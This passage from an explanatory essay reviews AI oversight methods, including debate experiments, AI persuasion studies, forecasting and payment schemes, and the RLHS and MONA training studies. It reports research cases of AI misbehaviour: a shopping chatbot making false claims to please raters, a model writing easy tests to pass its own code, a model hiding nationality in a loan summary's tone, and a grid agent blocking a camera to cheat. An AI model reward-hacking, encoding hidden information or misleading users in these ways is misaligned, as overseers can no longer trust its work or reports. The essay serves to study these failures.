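The guarantee has other limits. The estimator needs at least eight times as much compute for each extra part in a split, so the prover can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument d levels deep, so it shrinks with every level. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, the reward is 1/256 of a point, which could be hard for a model to learn from if the judge's verdicts are noisy. The original 2025 theorem had an error in its definition of stability,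 which the researchers corrected in July 2026.

The procedure may also work differently in practice than in theory. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, tested it by training language models on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Plans with no answer key

A competition problem has a right answer, and a critic can often point to one step that the judge can check. A judge can just as easily confirm that a clinic plan lacks a roof survey, but a confident false objection to the plan's staffing forecast may sound as convincing as a true one. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, judges will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that critics will help with such questions.

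Barnes and Christiano are more pessimistic. They believe many important decisions lack supporting arguments short or sturdy enough to check through debate. An experienced hospital manager might correctly sense that a staffing plan will fail but be unable to explain why, step by step, to an outsider. A judge that rewards only checkable arguments would tend to ignore this kind of knowledge.

Training failures would also be harder to notice. Kenton's team could see the judge becoming less reliable because they had the true answers. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. This could catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss mistakes that both judges make.

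A health office could test a critic on finished projects that the critic hasn't seen. It could give the critic the original plans for a hundred clinics that have since opened and check whether its objections predicted the clinics' problems better than an official working alone. It could then check whether officials who read the critiques still read the plans themselves. However, old plans won't contain the tricks that a proposer might learn by competing against the critic.

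## Rival AI arguments put to human judges

Testing a critic on old clinic plans would show whether its objections were right, but not whether an official chooses better after hearing a proposer and a critic argue. Several research teams have tested this on ordinary people, using questions with known answers. Hearing both sides usually helped, but the benefit ranged from large to barely noticeable, and one team found that a debater's style could affect the verdict.

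### A text the judges couldn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question about a text that the debaters could see but the judge couldn't. The debates helped human judges substantially, and the judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

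It isn't obvious that training both debaters to persuade would make judges more accurate, because the dishonest debater also becomes more persuasive. Accuracy rises only if the honest debater improves more. This is plausible when the text contains a sentence that settles the question, since showing it to the judge helps only the honest debater.

### Unfamiliar science

An official can usually read the plan herself, so a debate about a text hidden from the judge doesn't perfectly model her job. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, using what the model already knew. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

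In one debate, the honest debater correctly argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other falsely claimed that the country had only funded research and decided such flights weren't viable, arguing that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

The researchers recruited people online and told them not to look anything up. Participants chose the statement they thought was true and gave their confidence, then read the debate and chose again. A separate group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

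| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The debates led about as many people to correct a wrong answer as the single adviser did. They had better results overall because they led far fewer people to abandon a right answer. The single adviser also raised confidence the most, while accuracy fell slightly.

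The debate group started below 50%, so some of its gain could be a rebound from an unlucky start, but probably not all of it. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 moved to the right one, compared with the 13 or 14 we would expect from random switching. But the two groups' final scores differ by just 9 points, which could be chance with so few people. After hearing both sides, more than two in five still chose the false statement.

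Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, and some of the experiments tested groups of judges. Accuracy barely changed when judges discussed the debate for a few minutes, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting looked better, as the accuracy of three-person groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence.

These groups never met, however. The researchers formed 72 of them afterwards by combining people who had read the same debate, so the result reuses data from the other experiments. Individual members improved by about 13 points, compared with 19 for the groups, so most of the gain seems to come from the debate itself.

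AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to reach a consensus than when they decided by majority vote, because copies in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and most of the AI judges already knew the answers.

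The study has other limits. All the participants spoke English as their first language and did paid online surveys, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. Each question also depended on a single fact, whereas a clinic plan depends on many facts and on forecasts that nobody can look up.

### Claims people already have opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a topic on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. A firm belief in masks doesn't settle that question and could even mislead a judge. Both debaters were GPT-4o and cited scientific sources, and the judges could question the debaters.

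Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among people with mainstream views and seemed to help sceptics a little. For sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

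Relying on one adviser can be risky. In the single-adviser sessions, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right, persuading 75% of the judges who had started out wrong.

Whether debate is worth the trouble therefore depends on how often the adviser would be right. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right in about 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 37% where it was wrong. The researchers made the adviser right about half the time, which gives the 60% average. If people reacted the same way to a better adviser, one that was right 70% of the time would match the debates, and one that was right 90% of the time would beat them, with judges reaching about 79%. A health office might do well to listen to a single excellent adviser about roofs, but it would be hard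 to know whether the adviser is that good on nurse recruitment.

### Style in detective stories

In those two studies, both debaters argued in roughly the same way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater uses a style chosen to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a short detective story that the judge hadn't read. Both had read the whole story, and neither could invent facts.

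The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles. The debater kept returning to its opening facts, wrote at greater length, used legal and forensic jargon, or relied on a fallacy such as a false dilemma. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person.

Across 369 judges, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This happened whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The long version also contained an extra supporting reason, so its effect may not be due to style alone.

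Judges sided with the first speaker 71% of the time in the plain debates, 67% when the first speaker used one of the styles, and 50% when the second speaker did. Compared with the plain debates, the styles helped only the second speaker. This could be noise, because only 72 people judged plain debates, but it makes the 8.6-point average harder to interpret.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six AI judges moved towards the altered side and none moved away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond that the jargon added nothing. The screening may be realistic in one respect, though, because a proposer trained on an official's choices would also keep the styles that worked.

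Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the stories differed a lot in difficulty, so it may only show that the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first were easier.

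Noticing the style might make judges less likely to be swayed by it. Only 30% of the judges who saw an altered debate could say afterwards which side had been altered. Those judges chose the altered side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. However, the researchers asked after the verdict, and judges who had already rejected one side may have been readier to call it biased. Familiarity with the style made no difference.

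Relying on physical evidence seemed to help judges in one story, in which a necklace vanishes from a bedroom and one suspect is a guest whose pointed heels dent the carpet. Among the judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence such as the heel marks named the right person, compared with 4 of the other 16. In another story, the judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

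### One persuader and no opponent

A debater can also gain an advantage by making more claims than its opponent or the judge can deal with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed a policy with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

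The debaters moved people's agreement with the policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something else. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further. Letting the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

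The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very bad at spotting false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that when people weren't confident of their answer, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False arguments did relatively worse against people who were already confident of the truth, but an official is unlikely to have a firm view about what nurses will accept in three years.

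These results, like those for the chatbots that learned to mislead their raters, involve a single persuader, so they don't show that a false claim would survive an opponent who was free to answer it. But they suggest that an opponent who can answer only three of 37 claims won't help much.

### Whether persuasion carries over into the world

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real decisions. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than humans, even when the human side was only a 30-to-60-second campaign video. The newer results could reflect better models, better prompts or a different kind of human opponent.

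Hackenburg and colleagues tried to measure something closer to real behaviour by asking people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small real-world effects than to experiments, and so places its overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

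Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies hasn't carried over to the real world, because if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now. This is a reasonable challenge, though effective covert persuasion might be hard to see. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be difficult to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence.

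Hackenburg and colleagues accept several of these points. Their participants were paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a chatbot that long. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Most of these obstacles protect the health official less than they protect a voter. Reading the proposals is her job, so the proposers already have her attention. The effect would fade by the following spring, but that won't help her if she signs a contract the same week. Her colleagues, time to check and responsibility for the result could protect her, but the experiments gave their participants none of these.

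### When hearing both sides helps

The studies of debate conflict less than their titles suggest, because they gave their debaters and judges different things to work with.

| Study | What the debaters had | What the judge had to go on | Judges right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A text hidden from the judge | Arguments about the text | Up to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources | Citations and answers to questions | 70% |
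| Carro and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | Arguments and their own memory | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, plain debates | The whole story | The facts each side chose to mention | 51% |

Rahman and colleagues cite the first figure for Khan and colleagues' human judges. The questions also differed in difficulty, so the table can't show that better evidence caused the higher scores. Still, the order makes sense, because a debater who has a fact the judge lacks, and can show that it is genuine, can offer more than style. In the detective stories, both sides interpreted the same facts, and judges did little better than chance even when the debates had no added jargon. Liu and colleagues didn't ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so it's unclear whether the plain debates helped.

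It also matters whether both sides use the same tactics. If the honest and dishonest debaters both write at length, the advantage might cancel out, as it might among chatbot developers, but the deciding fact would be harder to find. Nobody seems to have tested this with the styles that Liu and colleagues used, or let an opponent respond to those styles. A word limit for both sides might help. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted both its length and its speed, but they didn't test a word limit alone.

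Judges' confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy in only some of these settings. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. In the detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore make a panel of officials more accurate on one question and less accurate on another.

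Style matters least when the official can check a claim herself, such as the claim that the roof survey is missing. If the two sides disagree about whether nurses will move to the town, and there are no records from similar clinics, she is in much the same position as the judges of the detective stories.

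## Rewarding proposers for results instead of for being chosen

Many of the problems described so far come from rewarding proposers for approval. The health office could instead pay nothing for winning and pay later based on results, such as whether the clinic opened on time and what it cost to run. A developer could do the same in training by rewarding a model for actual outcomes instead of ratings, so that a flattering summary would earn nothing by itself.

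Rewarding results is fairly easy when someone can try every proposal with little effort. A programmer can run three versions of a function and reward the one that works, and Wen and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded true correctness. It quickly gets harder when each trial takes a lot of work, as it did when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out each idea. The health office can build only one clinic, so two of its three plans will never have results.

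Paying for results also leaves some reward for winning. Suppose a proposer gets $10,000 if its clinic meets its targets and nothing otherwise. A proposer whose plan has a 10% chance of success then gains $1,000 on average if the office picks it, so it still has an incentive to win. If the office also charged $10,000 for a failure, the same proposer would lose $8,000 on average. Only proposers with a better than even chance of success would gain from being picked.

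### Gaining by running down the better plan

Suppose the office asks an expert, who could be a person or a model, to forecast whether plans A and B will succeed. It will carry out whichever plan gets the higher forecast and then penalize the expert by the Brier score for that plan, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. The expert knows that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance.

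If the expert reports honestly, the office builds A, and the expected charge is:

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If the expert instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the office builds B, and the expected charge is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

The expert does better by giving A, the better plan, a falsely low forecast so that the town chooses B. The forecast for B is honest, and nobody tests the false one for A. B is also easier to predict, because it almost always fails. The expert has no plan in the contest and isn't rewarded for approval, yet rewarding accuracy on real results cuts the town's chance of a successful clinic from 60% to 10%.

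Markets can have the same problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, and the organiser uses the forecasts to pick one and cancels all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this can reward false forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecasts so far give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

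The market pays traders for improving the forecast of the option that the company chooses. If the last trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader gets paid for correcting the solar forecast.

### Sometimes choosing at random

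Chen and colleagues show how to remove this incentive by giving every plan some chance of being carried out. The office then divides the charge by that chance:

charge = (forecast − result)² / chance of carrying out the plan

Suppose the office carries out the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. The expert is rarely charged for the forecast on the other plan, but that charge is 20 times as large. On average, the expert is charged as much as if the office had tested both plans. The average charge for honest forecasts is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, or 0.33 in total. Reporting 5% for A raises the total to about 0.63.

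Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the rarely graded ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The drawback is that the office must sometimes build a clinic it expects to fail, which in this example lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. Picking the worse plan less often would make that drop smaller, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that it also makes the payments vary more and raises the largest possible loss. If the office happened to pick B and B succeeded, the honest expert's charge would be 16.2, whereas an ordinary Brier score never exceeds 1. If B's chance of being picked were 1% instead of 5%, the charge would be 81.

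The official would also have to build whichever plan the draw picks. When it picks plan B, she has a strong reason to ignore it and build A, and an expert who expects this can safely lie about A again. Random choice seems more practical for small, frequent decisions. For example, in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated learning agents that improved by making forecasts for many such decisions and being scored this way.

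Using several experts can avoid the need for random choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores each expert on how much more accurate it was than its rivals, and has the decision maker use the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose two experts know the true chances and one reports 5% for A. The decision maker still builds A because the other honestly reports 60%, and the expert who lied ends up 0.30 behind. Experts also no longer gain by getting an easily predicted plan like B chosen, because their rivals can predict it just as well.

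This method encourages honest forecasts only for the chosen plan. Relative scores also don't penalize mistakes that all the experts share. If two copies of one model make the same error about nurses' pay, they tie. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under certain conditions, random choice can also be avoided by having experts report at the same time without seeing one another's forecasts. None of them can then be sure which option their own report will lead to.

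### Giving the expert a stake in the result

The office could also give the expert a share of whatever the chosen plan achieves. An expert who owns part of the result wants the office to pick A, because A is more likely to succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out every way of paying an expert that encourages both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of its value. When the decision maker has no private information, the payments all have this form:

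payment = f(m) × (y − m) + ∫₀ᵐ f(z) dz + C

Here m is the expert's forecast of the plan's value, y is the value it turns out to have, and C is a constant. The function f gives the size of the expert's stake, which can't be negative and can't shrink as the forecast rises. The simplest version that also rewards an accurate forecast has f(m) = m and no constant, which gives:

payment = my − m²/2

If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an expert who recommends A and honestly forecasts a 60% chance of success expects to earn 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18, or 0.18. Recommending B with an honest forecast of 10% has an expected payment of only 0.005. Exaggerating A's chance to 90% lowers the expected payment to 0.135.

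Oesterheld and Conitzer explain this as a sale of shares whose price rises as the expert buys more. Each share pays $1 if the plan succeeds. The expert should keep buying until the next share costs more than its expected payout, so the number of shares bought reveals how likely the expert thinks the plan is to succeed.

The office can now always build the recommended plan, but it learns less, because payments of this kind can't give the expert a reason to reveal anything about the plan beyond its expected value. For a clinic, the office can't also reward an accurate forecast of the risk that costs will double, because the expert would then favor plans whose costs are easy to predict.

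The payments also go to experts who add nothing. An expert with a stake in the clinic profits from its success even if the official would have picked the same plan without the expert's advice, whereas a trader in a prediction market who agrees with the current forecast earns nothing on average. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for contracts that get experts to gather useful information while limiting such overpayment.

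Experts also may not profit when the project goes badly, which rules out paying critics by letting them bet that a plan will fail. A critic who had bet against plan B would want the office to build B and the roof to collapse. The office could instead give the critic a stake in whichever plan it builds, so that the critic earns more when a true warning about the roof leads to a better clinic.

All these methods assume that the expert cares only about the payment, which isn't true of most proposers. If a vendor will make $300,000 from building plan B, a few hundred dollars for an honest forecast won't matter. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Craig Boutilier, proposes compensating experts when the decision maker picks an option they like less. Here, that could mean paying the vendor about $300,000 to admit that A is better. The office would also need to know how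 much the vendor wants to win, which is even harder to measure if the proposer is a model with a learned incentive.

### Raters who see what happened next

A developer could also keep using ratings but collect them only after the rater has seen some consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, such as a television's resolution, but the shopper had to ask the chatbot about them. The shopper then bought a product or left.

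To train the chatbots, the researchers used a larger language model as the shopper. In the ordinary version, it compared two conversations right after making its decisions. In the hindsight version, it saw a simulated outcome before comparing them, such as whether the television it had bought had 8K resolution. Training used 10,000 comparisons for each task.

The researchers used a score called true utility to measure how well a shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price of the one the shopper chose, so the best possible score was 1.

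When a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of them did.

Then 200 people tried the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who bought something could return it.

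| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were at first about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, even though one led them to much worse purchases. An A/B test based on first impressions would have slightly favoured the worse chatbot. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study also rated the AI's research ideas too generously until they saw the experiments.

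The human results come from only ten scenarios with prewritten answers, so they are less certain than 200 participants might suggest. People also took no part in the training, which used simulated outcomes. A simulator can look up a television's resolution in a table, but not how many nurses will want to work in a town three years from now.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can help even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as it isn't given what the chatbot told the shopper, because then the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. The health office could easily break this condition by accident. If the simulation of plan B used the plan's own staffing forecast, an overly optimistic forecast would make the simulated results too optimistic. However, a separate simulator could run all three plans, including the two that nobody will build.

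### Why rewarding results can also go wrong

Results arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Suppose one proposer's plans succeed 70% of the time and another's 60%. The weaker proposer will have at least as many successes as the stronger one about 40% of the time after ten projects each, and about 8% of the time after a hundred each. By the time the health office has its first result, the vendor may have replaced the model that wrote the plan.

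Measured results are also open to reward hacking. If the reward depends on the opening date, the clinic could open on time with half its rooms locked. If it depends on the number of patients seen, doctors could split each appointment into two visits. A capable proposer could prepare for this by specifying in the plan how people will measure its success.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) produced this kind of behaviour in a programming task. A model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then write programs that passed them without solving the problem. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, because making the tests easy helped the model get reward only when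 it later wrote the program.

Their proposed remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards each action only for:

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the step will be later, without waiting to see what happens. The model can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. Training no longer rewards the model for writing easy tests, because the later reward for passing them doesn't count towards the earlier step. In the programming task, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the other model but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

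In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to approve or reject the loan. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, but with MONA it didn't. The ordinarily trained model described a Welsh applicant's income and expenses favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the same figures left "very little disposable income".

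The third task was a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' published data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

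That agent had a perfect overseer, which a health office won't have. When Heath replaced the overseer with a model trained to recognise good and bad behaviour, the best version still didn't cheat, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath used much less training than the original experiment. More training might raise that figure, but it might also bring back the cheating, because an agent that rarely manages to push in one box has had little chance to learn to cheat by pushing in two.

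### Whether to judge before or after the result

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. In a version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and they based their approval of the summary on the outcome. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer beforehand, not on what happens afterwards.

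Judging plans beforehand caused trouble in most of the earlier cases, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't solve this. A model can still gain by making the overseer expect good consequences, so MONA won't stop a chatbot from flattering its users. Liang's method addresses flattery within a single conversation, while MONA addresses schemes that need several steps. Each experiment tested a method on the problem it was designed for, so neither shows which method would work better overall.

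If a model writes a sixty-page clinic plan and the official judges it once, the whole plan is a single step, so MONA does little. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The official could approve the roof survey first, then the building design, then the hiring plan. She would still have to judge the hiring plan without knowing whether nurses will come.

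MONA also loses good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving each move would probably have discouraged it. Training on the result was safe in Go because the rules define winning perfectly. When the goal is badly measured, a strange move could be brilliant or a way to cheat, and the overseer may not know which. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from AI were still too small to justify this loss, and recommended MONA mainly for future, more capable systems.

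Basing approval on better forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could set up a prediction market on each step, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then see the high forecast and approve the step without learning about the trick.

### Paying partly for winning and partly for results

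The health office could combine paying for approval with paying for results by asking each bidder to state a forecast with its bid and charging the winner if the forecast proves wrong. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) studies auctions of this general kind, which use scoring rules because bidders know more than the organiser about the quality of their offers.

The charge has to be large to outweigh the value of winning. Suppose a bidder has a 70% chance of opening the clinic on time and would make $300,000 from the contract. Forecasting 70% gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, while claiming 95% gives it a one-in-two chance. If the winner pays its Brier score multiplied by a fixed amount, that amount must be more than about $755,000 for the honest forecast to earn more on average than the exaggerated one.

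At that rate, an honest winner that opened late would owe about $370,000, more than its profit. Careful firms might raise their prices or stay away, while a firm willing to go bankrupt could ignore the charge, just as the low bidders could abandon a job. A performance bond could help with that, but firms would probably add its cost to their bids too.

Deferred pay avoids having to collect money from a firm that has already spent it. The office could hold back half the vendor's profit for two years and release it if running costs stay close to the forecast. The vendor would then have a reason to forecast high costs, to be safe, but competition for the contract would push it to forecast low ones. These pressures could roughly balance, but only if the office holds back about the right amount. The vendor could also protect its payment by cutting services, so the office would need to check waiting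 times as well as costs.

A penalty for misstatement is narrower because it applies only to claims the proposer knew or should have known were false, such as a claim that an engineer had already surveyed the roof. An honest proposer wouldn't lose money just because its clinic had bad luck. The office can also check such claims in the losing plans, so this is one of the few penalties that doesn't depend on which clinic it builds. If the office checks one plan in five and a false claim is worth $50,000 to the proposer, the penalty must be more than $250,000 to deter lying, assuming that every check finds the lie.

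This works for surveys, wages and prices that exist when the proposer writes the plan. It works less well for a prediction that nurses will move to the town, because the proposer may have sincerely believed it even if it turns out wrong. The office could still require the proposer to keep its internal estimates, and penalise it if those were much more pessimistic than the published ones. A model trained under that rule might learn to avoid writing down its doubts.
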